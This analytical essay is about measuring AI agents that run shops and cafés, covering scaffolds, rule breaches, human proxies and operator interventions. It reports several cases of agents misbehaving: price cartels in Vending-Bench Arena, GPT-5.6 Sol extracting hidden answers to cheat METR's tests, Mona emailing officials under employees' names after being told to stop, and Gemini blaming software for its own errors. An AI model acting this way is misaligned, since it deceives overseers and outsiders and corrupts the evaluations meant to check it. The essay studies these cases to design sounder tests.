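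Scaffolding also affects how many tokens an agent uses, even when it makes little difference to success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and 2.6 million with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task among combinations of three harnesses and two models, while success rates differed by at most eight percentage points. If a money-earning test charges agents for computing, such gaps affect their profits. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' August test each used about $405 of computing, so halving that would have saved about $200, four times what the average agent spent from its cash.

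Helpful software can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares set-ups in which the harness does every critical step with others that leave everything to the model. The models tied when the harness did the work and differed when they had to do it themselves, although the weakest could then fail on a clerical step before their judgement mattered. In a shop, software that refuses any price below cost would protect every agent from selling at a loss, including those that would never have noticed it. Showing the agent the cost and letting it set the price, as Anthropic did in the second phase, tests more of the agent's own judgement.

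### Freezing the set-up or logging changes

An operator who wants to compare models has good reason to keep the set-up fixed. Backlund told Latent Space that an evaluation should ideally stay the same once it exists, because any change means rerunning all the models, which is expensive. Vending-Bench therefore gives every model the same simple scaffold. When Andon Labs wanted to improve the scaffold, it released Vending-Bench 2 as a separate test, so nobody has to compare scores from before and after a change.

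Keeping a set-up fixed also preserves its faults. The first Vending-Bench didn't use caching, so Andon Labs paid more for every run. The founders also concede that even a simple scaffold may happen to suit one model better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends trying the same models with several scaffolds if the aim is to judge the models. In a test of a product that a company will use, the scaffold can count as part of the product.

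A frozen set-up makes less sense in a long run. Andon Market has a three-year lease, and a business owner would learn little about the agents on sale in 2029 from a shop that still used its opening-day model. The operator can allow upgrades in such a run but should log the date, the old and new versions, and the reason for each one. *Position* (2026) calls for similar records in coding tests, including the model, the harness version and the environment. A money-earning test also needs a set of accounts for each period between changes. Replacing the model should start a new run, and the operator should begin it by listing the stock and debts that the new agent inherits.

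An operator with several shops can learn more by upgrading them at different times. If Anthropic had given the customer database to London a month before New York, it could have compared the two offices during that month. Suppose London's weekly profit rose by $120 and New York's by $40. The database would account for about $80 of London's rise if the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Two offices are too few to be sure of that, but this is better evidence than comparing one shop before and after six simultaneous changes.

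Upgrades can also contain advice. An operator who sees an agent selling below cost and adds a display of purchase costs has spotted the mistake and given the agent a way to fix it. Unless the rules provided for the change, it is an intervention, just as a message telling the agent to raise its prices would be. This problem doesn't arise if the operator set the upgrade's date and content before the run, because nobody chose it in response to the agent's mistakes.

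A complete tool list makes it easier to distinguish repairs from upgrades. Fixing the card system in Bottleneck Labs' July run would have been a repair, but adding a second payment method that wasn't on the list would have been an upgrade, even if it solved the same problem.

### Tools that the agent requests or builds

Knowing which tools a business needs is part of running it, so it would be odd to forbid an agent from buying or writing accounting software when a human founder could do either. Letting an agent write its own instructions and tools also reduces the operator's influence, because the agent depends less on a scaffold that may happen to suit a rival model. The Andon Labs founders like this idea in principle, but told Latent Space that current models do it badly. When they let models build their own tools for a business like Vending-Bench, the models produced overly complicated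 inventory systems with unnecessary features and didn't improve them gradually through use. Petersson thought that models were better at writing tools for other people than for themselves.

Tools that an agent builds should count as its own work, and the computing it uses to build them should count as a cost. Requests for tools need more care, since the operator decides what to supply. If an agent asks for "a way to track orders" and an engineer spends two days building a customer database with automatic warnings about late deliveries, much of the benefit comes from the engineer. The operator can avoid this by publishing a catalogue before the run, with a price for each tool, and supplying exactly what an agent orders from it. Every agent in a comparison should have the same catalogue, whether or not it asks for one.

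The software that enforces spending limits and records payments and messages should run somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent that can edit its own scaffolding might remove a spending limit or switch off the log, perhaps only to fix a slow program.

### Scoring forbidden actions

An operator can make some actions impossible by withholding a tool. If the operator relies on a rule instead, the agent can still break it, so the operator also needs to decide how to score an agent that does. For example, a business agent needs email to deal with suppliers but can also use it to fix prices. Petersson told Latent Space that in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the simulation in which several agents compete, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly formed price cartels, which would be illegal in a real market.

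In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that how testers score rule breaches can affect a result more than anything else. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Bottleneck Labs used in its July run, on over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so the figure doesn't measure how long the model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

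The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates from the same set of attempts:

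| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks.

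The same could happen in a money-earning test, because an agent has most reason to cheat when honest trade is going badly. Suppose an operator runs an agent ten times. In six runs it makes an honest profit of $100. In the other four it loses $50 on honest trade but sends false invoices and finishes $500 ahead. If all income counts, the average profit is $260. If the operator leaves out the four runs with false invoices, the average is $100. If the operator keeps all ten runs and removes only the invoice income, the average is $40. The $40 average is the best measure of what the agent can earn honestly, and leaving out the dishonest runs more than doubles it.

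Removing the income isn't enough to discourage cheating, though. An agent that loses only its illegal gains when caught is no worse off for having tried. If *G* is the gain from a breach, *q* the chance that the operator detects it and *P* an additional penalty, cheating has a positive expected value whenever

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qP*

If an agent gains $500 by breaking a rule and has an 80% chance of being detected, the penalty has to be at least $125 to remove the incentive. The simplest penalty is to count the whole run as a failure, as METR does with individual tasks. That seems right for fraud, but too harsh for an agent that sends one email over a daily limit during a year of good trading. An operator can divide breaches into those that fail the run and those that carry a fixed fine, as long as the operator writes the list before the run begins.

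It is also unclear whether to blame the model or its set-up for a breach. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often coding agents took forbidden shortcuts, first with each model's usual scaffold and then with a shared one. The rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither change was statistically significant. This suggests that the tendency to cheat comes mostly from the model, though the test could have missed a modest effect. METR, however, believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats.

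Operators should publish the exact wording of the rules they gave the agent. In August, Bottleneck Labs gave its agent a short instruction to make as much money as possible, which didn't mention false invoices. Those are illegal anyway, so they can fairly count against the agent. Breaking a limit the operator invented, such as a maximum number of emails a day, should count against an agent only if the operator told the agent about the limit.

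## People who sign, prove identity and do physical work for the agent

An agent needs people for some jobs, whatever tools it has. A bank opens accounts only for customers it can identify, and someone has to carry in milk left at the back door. A person who does such a job distorts the test result if she also makes a decision that the agent should have made. An operator therefore needs to know, for each act, who decided what to do and whether the person could have refused.

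### Contracts made by software

An agent needs a human signature less often than Suleyman's remarks suggest. The US Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 covers contracts formed by an "electronic agent", a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it at the time. A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because such a program helped to form it, if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did.

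The contract normally binds whoever put the program to work. The official comment on the uniform act treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and generally makes that person responsible for the results. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which summarises US common law for judges, a computer program can't be an "agent" in the legal sense, because only a person can. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, and ordered the airline to pay.

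When the agent at Andon Market orders greeting cards, Andon Labs owes the money, even if nobody at the company knew about the order. The agent has no debts or property of its own, although Andon Market's website called the shop "AI-owned" and was signed "Luna, Owner".

The uniform act also lets individuals undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a program, the program gave them no chance to correct it, and they act promptly. A company does not have this right when its own program makes the mistake. If an agent in California ordered 6,000 napkins by accident, its operator would have to rely on the supplier's goodwill or the ordinary law of mistake.

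Liability can also arise outside contracts. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at KTH in Stockholm, asked in an interview with AP (2026) who would be to blame if a customer at Andon Labs' café got food poisoning. Under EU law, the "food business operator" is responsible for food safety, and only a natural or legal person can be one, so responsibility falls on the company behind the café. Karakaya also worried that a company might lack the organisation to catch an agent's mistakes in time, a problem that assigning liability afterwards doesn't fix.

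### Bank accounts and cards for agents

Opening a bank account requires a person. Under federal customer-identification rules, a US bank must obtain each new customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual, and then verify the customer's identity. The regulations allow individuals, companies, partnerships and other entities with legal personality to be customers, and an AI model is none of these. A company can be a customer, but someone has to act for it, and the bank generally has to identify at least one individual who controls it.

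The bank decides what information a founder must give to open an account, such as her date of birth, and she decides only whether to apply. In most tests she applies before the run, so the account counts as one of the supplied resources.

Financial companies now market accounts and cards for agents, and Bottleneck Labs used two such products in its July run. The agent, Saul, had a bank account from Meow, which it could operate through an API, and a virtual Visa card from AgentCard. Saul could also use Meow to create a card that worked at only one merchant. With an ordinary account, a person would have had to approve each payment or give Saul the password.

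With these products, a human account holder still opens the account and is responsible for it, but she makes one decision at the start, about how much money the agent can spend. In a run with 40 purchases, she loses up to 40 chances to refuse a purchase.

The products were also unreliable in July. When both cards failed, Saul tried to pay by bank transfer and traced Meow's account to the underlying bank, Grasshopper. The transfer failed because Bottleneck Labs had given Saul keys to Meow's software interface but no login. Saul finally emailed the supplier, TestFi, to ask for transfer instructions. This apparently worked, since the $99.50 left the account. If someone at TestFi made an exception for Saul, that should count in the agent's favour, because it approached this outsider by itself.

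Approving a payment differs from opening an account because the agent has already chosen the payee and the amount. The approver can only decide whether to refuse, which takes judgement. An operator who only wants to limit losses can set a limit in the payment software instead. A $200 limit blocks a $250 purchase whether or not it is wise, and applies equally to every agent in a comparison.

### Identity checks on marketplaces and websites

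Suleyman's original test had the agent sell on Amazon or Walmart.com, where it would face another identity check. Under the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, online marketplaces in the US must collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact details of high-volume sellers. A seller counts as high-volume after 200 sales of new goods worth at least $5,000 in total within twelve months. An agent aiming for $1 million in sales would reach the $5,000 threshold at 0.5% of its target. Someone at the operator's company can supply the details without learning what the agent sells.

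In Sweden, whether an agent needs a person to prove identity depends largely on BankID, an electronic identity service developed by a consortium of banks. The computer scientist Monperrus describes it as almost a monopoly. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, could apply for an outdoor seating permit because the police website didn't require BankID. If it had, a person would have had to log in, and Mona would have seemed less independent even though its ability was the same.

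A CAPTCHA is a test that a website's owner uses to detect software and keep it out, so an operator who solves one for the agent gives the owner a false answer. A founder who identifies herself to a bank, by contrast, answers truthfully. Solving a CAPTCHA takes a few seconds and involves no business judgement, but the rules should still forbid doing this for the agent unless the website's owner agrees.

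Saul stayed within such a rule in July when it asked the founder of the patients' forum, who was entitled to agree, to post on its behalf. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, seems to have a stricter limit. According to Andon Market's post, Luna can't create accounts on sites like Hacker News, even with permission.

### What the agents arranged and what Andon Labs signed

Andon Labs signed the leases for both of its premises before the agent had chosen anything, so the leases count as supplied resources rather than work done by a human proxy. Good Morning America reports that the founders signed for the San Francisco shop and then gave Luna its instructions. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports the same order in Stockholm. The street, floor area and rent were also supplied, so Luna's results can't show whether it would have picked a good location.

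Luna arranged the renovation of the shop. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, it had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. It found painters on the review site Yelp, sent them an enquiry, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture and put up shelves. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that hiring tradesmen was fairly simple, since it took an email and a payment, but that Luna had much more trouble with job interviews.

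Mona had to deal with more paperwork. Andon Labs told it to run the café at a profit, be friendly, work out the details and ask for tools if it needed them. Once it had the lease, Mona listed its tasks by priority, including registering as a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. AP reports that Mona set up electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also designed the menu, according to Andon Labs' account in Euronews (2026).

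The café's electricity contract runs for three years, according to *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* on the coffee trade site Qahwa World. AP found no clear end date for the experiment, so the company may owe money for electricity or a cancellation fee after the café closes. A person who read the contract before signing might have asked for a shorter one. If nobody did, the decision was Mona's, and any cancellation fee belongs in the café's accounts.

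In both cities the agent also chose the staff. The first line of Mona's advertisement for a barista disclosed that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). About 30 people applied, some with doctorates. Mona looked for someone who could make coffee and interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years of experience doing so, over Zoom, using only a voice.

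Andon Labs, however, is the employer and guarantees the staff's pay. It presents this as a safeguard, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. It also had little choice, because an agent with no legal personality can select workers but can't be a party to their contracts. An employer has to withhold taxes, and workers who don't get their wages need someone to sue. Even the application for a US employer's tax number must normally name an individual responsible for the business.

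As the employer, Andon Labs could have refused to hire the people its agents chose. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it did, but a complete log would record each offer the agents proposed as well as each offer sent.

Andon Labs expects the current safeguards to end eventually. In its launch post, it predicted that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop" and that its guarantees to workers would become "intractable". It may be right about supervision, but even with more capable models, a person or company would still have to employ the staff unless legislators changed the law.

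### Emails in two employees' names

The people who signed, poured coffee and painted walls for these agents knew they were working for an agent. PYMNTS reports an exception in which Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

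Neither employee was a proxy, since neither had done anything. Mona used their identities without their consent. An official who gets an email from a named person can reasonably assume that the person has read the application and takes responsibility for it. If the email contained a false statement, the employee might have to show that she hadn't written it.

Borrowing the names may also have made the café money. If officials do answer people faster, the café could have got its licence sooner and sold alcohol for longer, and the accounts would have credited Mona with the extra sales. Mona could have asked a colleague to send the email instead. The colleague would then have been a real proxy, with a chance to read the message and refuse.

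The agent repeated the behavior after being told to stop. It may have disregarded the correction or lost it from its limited memory, as it lost old orders. Either way, an operator shouldn't rely on one chat message. The email software can lock the sender's name, add a line saying that the sender is an AI, and hold back any message signed with a staff member's name.

### What a signature is worth

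A signatory who is liable for a contract will read it and refuse a bad one, so the agent gets her judgement without paying for it. A signature is a formality, carrying out a decision the agent has already made, only when the signatory has nothing at stake.

Suppose an agent has $10,000 and wants to rent a stall. Half of the available stalls would earn it $8,000 and the other half would lose the whole $10,000, so on average it would lose $1,000. The agent's owner has to sign the lease. She makes no suggestions, but she recognises 60% of the bad stalls and refuses to sign for them. The agent now makes an average profit of $2,000.

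In general, if *b* is the share of contracts that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones she refuses, *L* the loss on each, *e* the share of good ones she refuses and *G* the gain on each, her veto changes the average result by

*V* = *b* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *b*) × *e* × *G*

Here this is 0.5 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $3,000. But a nervous owner can do harm. If she also refused 80% of the good stalls, the second term would be $3,200 and the agent would end up $200 worse off than with no veto. An agent's score may therefore be low because the signatory is timid or high because she is shrewd.

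The owner's signature also, in effect, lets the agent use her credit. If the stall costs $1,000 a month for two years, the lease commits her to $24,000, more than twice the agent's capital. The landlord accepts the deal because she can pay that amount. If the agent runs out of money after six months, she still owes $18,000.

Both problems shrink if the rules cap what the agent may commit to. The signatory would have to sign any lawful contract if the agent's remaining balance covered its full cost, including the cost of leaving early. She would then risk only the starting capital, which she had already agreed to risk, so she would have little reason to refuse. If she refused a contract that met these conditions, the refusal would be logged as an intervention.

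The cap rules out some reasonable businesses. Andon Market's three-year lease costs more than its agent's whole budget, so under this rule the operator would have to supply the premises, as Andon Labs did. Human founders do borrow beyond their means, but on their own credit. An agent could also do so if its lenders knew they could claim only the assets of the business. A separate limited-liability company can limit their claims in this way, though landlords often ask the owner of a new company for a personal guarantee.

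### A working test for proxies

A human helper contributes only a name or physical labor if someone who knew only the agent's instruction could do the act equally well. Otherwise, the helper is also supplying knowledge of the business, and part of the result is theirs.

The test concerns knowledge, so the imagined stranger has the same keys, legal authority and ordinary skills as the real helper. Almost any proxy act can then pass or fail, depending on what the agent has written:

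| Act | Instruction that leaves nothing to decide | Instruction that hands over a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract | Sign the attached order for 80 mugs | Sign with whichever supplier looks best |
| Hiring | Send this offer to the second applicant | Hire someone suitable |
| Passing an identity check | Enter the company's registered address | Describe the business so that the marketplace accepts it |
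| Stocking shelves | Put ten cans of cola in slot three | Fill the machine with whatever sells |
| Paying | Pay this $99.50 invoice today | Pay the urgent bills first |

An agent could do well by giving competent people vague instructions. A proxy who receives a vague instruction should therefore ask the agent what it means and wait for a reply, even when the answer is obvious to her, and the agent is responsible for the delay.

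Operators can check this after a run by taking a sample of instructions from the log, showing each one to two people who know nothing about the business, and asking what they would do. If both would do what the helper did, the act passes.

The rules should not allow some acts even though anyone could do them from the agent's instruction alone. Solving a CAPTCHA for the agent, for example, deceives the website's owner. The test also can't require a proxy to follow an illegal instruction. She has to refuse, and her refusal goes into the log because it may have saved the agent from a fine.

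Hired staff need separate treatment. When Mona told the café's baristas to cook eggs in a high-speed oven, they explained that the eggs would probably explode. A stranger who knew only the instruction might have put them in. Grzelczak also pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop the practice. Both pieces of advice fail the test, but a manager who hires an experienced barista is paying for his advice as well as his labour. Mona had preferred experience to doctorates when hiring, so it deserves some credit for the advice its staff gave.

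That reasoning applies only to people the agent found and whose wages appear in its accounts. Nextgov/FCW mentions a woman from Andon Labs, whom Mona didn't choose, who lives near the café, handles the register and the technical side, and rarely comes by. Her help would pass the test if she replaced the receipt paper on request, but not if she worked out why the register had stopped recording sales.

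### Paying for labour and for questions

Project Vend's agent paid an hourly fee for physical help, such as restocking or inspecting the machine, but could ask questions for free. Anthropic left the rate out of the published instructions.

Suppose labour costs $20 an hour and a visit takes half an hour, so each visit costs $10. According to the instructions, a slot in the machine holds about ten products. If each product earns 80 cents, refilling one empty slot brings in $8, which is $2 less than the visit costs. If the worker can refill five slots in the same half hour, the visit brings in $40, for a profit of $30. An agent that pays the fee therefore has to plan its restocking, whereas with free labour it could call someone out for a single can without the wasted visit reducing its profit.

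Free questions have the opposite effect, because an agent that can ask without paying should ask whenever the answer might help at all, including "What would you charge for this?" With every good answer, the agent's results then partly reflect the staff's judgement. Free questions can also let the agent avoid the inspection fee. Someone has to walk to the machine to answer "How many cans are left?", so the staff should have charged for that question as an inspection.

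If an agent must pay for every answer, say $5, it may sell a product without checking that it is legal. An operator can instead answer questions about law and safety for free, using a text written before the run, and decline to answer questions about business strategy. The agent could hire an outside consultant for strategic advice at the market price.

| | Questions free | Questions charged |
|---|---|---|
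| Labour free | Wasteful visits and constant requests for advice | Wasteful visits, and physical errands in place of questions |
| Labour charged | Careful use of staff time, heavy use of their advice | Careful use of both, but a reason to skip safety checks |

The fee also has to reflect when people work. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and placed expensive emergency orders to make up for it. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. If the café's accounts include no extra pay for that morning, Mona had no financial reason to avoid making staff do this again. Mona also wasted money by placing ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, but the accounts did include the $106 in delivery fees.

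Andon Labs reports that Mona also asked the baristas to pick up supplies on their way to work and pay with their own credit cards. A barista who agrees is lending money to the business. She can refuse, but that may be hard because the request comes from her manager. The rules should forbid such loans or record them as capital.

Wages can easily outweigh everything else in a business this quiet. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model's tokens cost as much as the café takes in, or more. If ten customers spend 70 kronor each, the café takes in 700 kronor, while one barista working eight hours at 160 kronor an hour would cost 1,280. These figures are only illustrative, but a café with so few customers would need to charge an unusually high price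 per cup to cover a full-time barista. An agent that gets its staff for free could keep the café open all day without noticing that wages would exceed its takings.

An employee at Andon Market told Pirate Wires that his job was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his AI supervisor "a damn near non-entity". An agent that paid his wages from its own budget would have had more reason to give him work. Pirate Wires also reported that the shop had dismissed an employee.

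### The time of people outside the test

A fee can compensate staff, who know that they are taking part, but not an official who has to deal with an agent's mistakes. Willison objects to Andon Labs' café because he thinks it unethical to take time from people who never agreed to take part, and he wants a human operator "in-the-loop for outbound actions that affect other people". The café's agent, Mona, applied for outdoor seating with a sketch it had generated without having seen the street, and the police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made mistakes in its orders, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY".

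One answer is that café owners also submit bad drawings and change their orders, and a supplier who is tired of a customer can add a fee or drop her. That answer fits suppliers better than the police, who can't turn away an applicant for being tiresome. A bad sketch also takes a person part of an evening to draw, which limits how many she sends. An agent can produce another in seconds for a few cents, while the official still has to read each one.

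Willison's proposal is good for outsiders but would give a person a veto over nearly everything a business agent does, because almost all its work consists of outbound actions. It would also be slow. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' August test sent 2,797 emails in 72 hours. Approving them at one minute each would have taken a person almost 47 hours.

Approval also improves the agent's work, because even a refusal without an explanation tells the agent that something is wrong. Any approver who had stood outside the café would have seen that Mona's sketch was wrong. Blocking it would have spared the police some trouble and given Mona a second attempt and possibly an earlier permit.

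An operator can keep most of the protection by narrowing what the approver looks at. She could see only first messages to a new contact and anything addressed to a public authority, and check them against a fixed list:

- Does the message come under the agent's own name and disclose that the sender is an AI?
- Are its factual claims true, as far as the attached documents show?
- Does the recipient have some reason to expect it?

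The person who screens the agent's messages should come from outside the team and know nothing about how the business is doing, so that she can't favour messages that seem likely to sell. She may pass or block a message but not edit it, and each block counts as an intervention. Screening adds some human judgement to the result, but readers can count the blocks, and strangers aren't exposed to harm for the sake of a cleaner experiment.

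This check would probably have stopped the emails in employees' names. It might have missed the error in the sketch, because a checker who had only Mona's documents might not have known the sketch was wrong, so for permits the operator would have to require a photograph of the site. The check also wouldn't have stopped the "EMERGENCY" emails, since those went to suppliers who already knew the café. For these suppliers, the ordering software could allow two changes per order and make the agent pay the supplier a fee for any more.

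## Nudges, restarts and rescues, and how to count them

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, had dismissed an employee. The company knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company also admitted "we had to remind her to act". Besides carrying out Luna's decision, staff brought it a problem it hadn't raised, then told it something that changed its answer.

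### The dismissal at Andon Market

Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that Luna had written an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, they opened the shop 68 minutes late.

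Luna forgave each late arrival. One morning the employee wrote that they would be in at 10:45. Luna answered "no problem at all", and the employee clocked in at 11:08. The handbook was no longer in Luna's memory. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the handbook and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the policy and proposed a documented verbal warning. It saw no case for dismissal yet because there was "no prior formal step on file", but offered to go further if Andon Labs saw a reason. Staff replied that they had already had formal conversations with the employee. Luna then reviewed the record and recommended dismissal or, alternatively, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.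 According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation, so a person told the employee.

Accounts of the episode differ on which model Luna ran on and whether it had issued warnings. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had issued warnings for months. Andon Labs' announcement, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces, names Claude Opus 4.8. Mint reports that Luna had issued no warnings, and Luna's remark that no formal step was on file supports this. People at Andon Labs may have given the warnings instead. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* describes offline conversations that Luna learned about only when a human manager mentioned them. If so, people were doing part of Luna's job before anyone prompted Luna.

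The record supports both "the agent fired someone" and "the operator led it there". Luna wrote the rule, weighed the evidence and recommended dismissal, although it had thought of a milder option. In the published messages, nobody told it to fire anyone. But Andon Labs chose the employee and the moment, asked a leading question, and removed Luna's main objection. It could also have rejected the recommendation. The Next Web reports that Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. This veto power is hard to reconcile with his claim in June, reported by Fortune, that the business had no human "decision-makers".

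Short versions of the story tend to leave out the operator. Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) credits the agent in its title. So does the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, and the entry's AI-generated summary doesn't mention the reminder. According to the entry's full title, the dismissal also led to financial losses. But the shop's balance had been falling since March, from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months according to NDTV, so most of that loss must have come before the dismissal.

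The episode shows that Luna could judge a case once someone had assembled it, but not that Luna could notice one unprompted. Luna reacted quickly to single events. When the same employee wrote that they were leaving the shop during a shift, Luna told them to come straight back and reported to the board that the door camera showed the shop empty. But the lateness was a problem only as a pattern, and Luna had answered each message separately. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, had between them approved all 26 requests for leave and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

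In a post about the shop, on Andon Market, Luna described asking the board for help when a tool broke or it was unsure of its strategy. This time it hadn't seen a problem, so it didn't ask. A log of only the agent's requests would therefore leave out the most consequential help in this episode.

### Replaying a decision with other models

Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four models recommended dismissal every time and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. After someone on X predicted that the older GPT-4o wouldn't fire the employee, Andon Labs tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

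These differences are evidence that Luna made a real choice. If the operator's messages had left only one possible answer, Terra would have given it too. But each model was replayed only three times, and a model that recommends dismissal just 37% of the time would still do so in all three replays about one time in twenty. Andon Labs' statement that "most models would have done the same" is true of the seven in this sample, but three replays give little evidence of how reliably any of them would.

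The replays also can't show whether Luna needed the help, because Andon Labs included its own guidance in them. To find out, Andon Labs would have to give the same model the attendance record without the reminder, then with the reminder but not the question about "the right fit", and finally with the news of the earlier conversations. The news would explain the decision if dismissals rose from none to nearly all at the last step, and the question would explain it if they rose when the question was added.

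Andon Labs came closer to such a comparison when Luna looked for a replacement. One applicant had changed jobs often, which the models read as broad experience. All 21 replays recommended hiring. When Andon Labs brought up the dismissed employee's conduct again, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna then failed to reach any of the references, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and recommended hiring again. Seventeen of the 21 replays did the same.

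The reminder therefore changed the next step for most of the models but not the outcome. Andon Labs finally required at least one successful reference check, which ruled the applicant out. The log should record that requirement as an operator decision, even though Andon Labs phrased it as a general hiring rule.

An operator can't rerun a real shop's month, but it can save the information the agent had when someone made a remark and rerun that one decision. If a share *q*₀ of replays reach the better decision without the remark and *q*₁ with it, and the decision is worth *G*, the average value of the remark is

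*V* = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *G*

In the mug example, the owner's remark about competitors' prices raised profit by $400 because it led the agent to raise its own price. Suppose the agent chose the higher price in 5 of 20 replays without the remark and in all 20 with it. The remark would then be worth 0.75 × $400, or $300. This method works best for single decisions with a known pay-off. A remark such as "stop deferring everything" could change hundreds of later decisions, and no single replay would capture that.

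### Four merchandise shops and an audience

The AI Village's 2025 merchandise contest shows how many kinds of help agents can receive in one short run. Four agents each set up an online shop and competed to make the most profit. AI Digest published the results in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent in last place, wrote and human editors corrected. Claude Opus 4 made $126 from 24 orders, Claude 3.7 Sonnet $68 from eight, OpenAI's o3 $39 from eight and Gemini $22 from four.

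The organisers had planned some help in advance. One of them, Adam, let the agents use his details wherever a site required a human to verify an account. But o3 still got stuck on CAPTCHAs when it tried to join the merchandise site Redbubble.

At first, spectators could also write in the chat, and on the second day some of them made up market trends. A user named BearSquirrel announced that squirrel-related stocks were down and Japanese bears were up, and others joined in. Gemini had been planning a picture of a neural network blooming like a flower, but nine minutes after the first message it switched to a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. It was the only agent to sell merchandise based on these trends.

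Gemini described the switch as adapting to "clear market demand". A real shopkeeper also has to decide which rumours to believe, so the messages tested something useful. But Gemini's rivals carried on with their own designs, and nobody knows how well the flower would have sold. Gemini earned $5.50 per order, slightly more than Opus's $5.25, so the bear doesn't seem to have been unusually unprofitable, though four orders are too few to say more.

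The organisers later closed the chat to humans. This made the contest cleaner from then on but split it into periods with and without advice, and the post gives only total profits. An agent that set up its shop while the chat was open could keep earning from early advice after the chat closed.

Gemini also needed rescuing. It reported one technical failure after another, and on day 99 of the village's calendar it published an article called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". The next day, two administrators, Zak and Larissa, intervened. Zak found that Gemini was misclicking because it was misusing a tool for locating buttons, and Gemini's computer was fully restarted.

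The restart gave Gemini back a working computer, which was guaranteed under the rules, but telling Gemini what it was doing wrong amounts to training it partway through the contest. Gemini apparently got both kinds of help in one session, in which case the results can't show which one mattered.

The timing suggests that at least one of them did. Gemini's shop opened 13 days before the end and its shirt went up five days before the end, according to the editors, who were correcting Gemini's claim that it had rushed to list the shirt with only a day left. Adam announced the results on day 106, so the upload happened at about the time of the rescue or just after it.

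The editors also noted that Gemini had emailed the helpdesk before publishing its plea, then ignored the reply. They attributed most of its "bugs" to its own mistakes, though its terminal did malfunction at one point. Anyone logging the episode from Gemini's account would have blamed the software for nearly everything and recorded that the agent was still waiting for help, when the helpdesk had already replied.

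### Corrections by customers and colleagues

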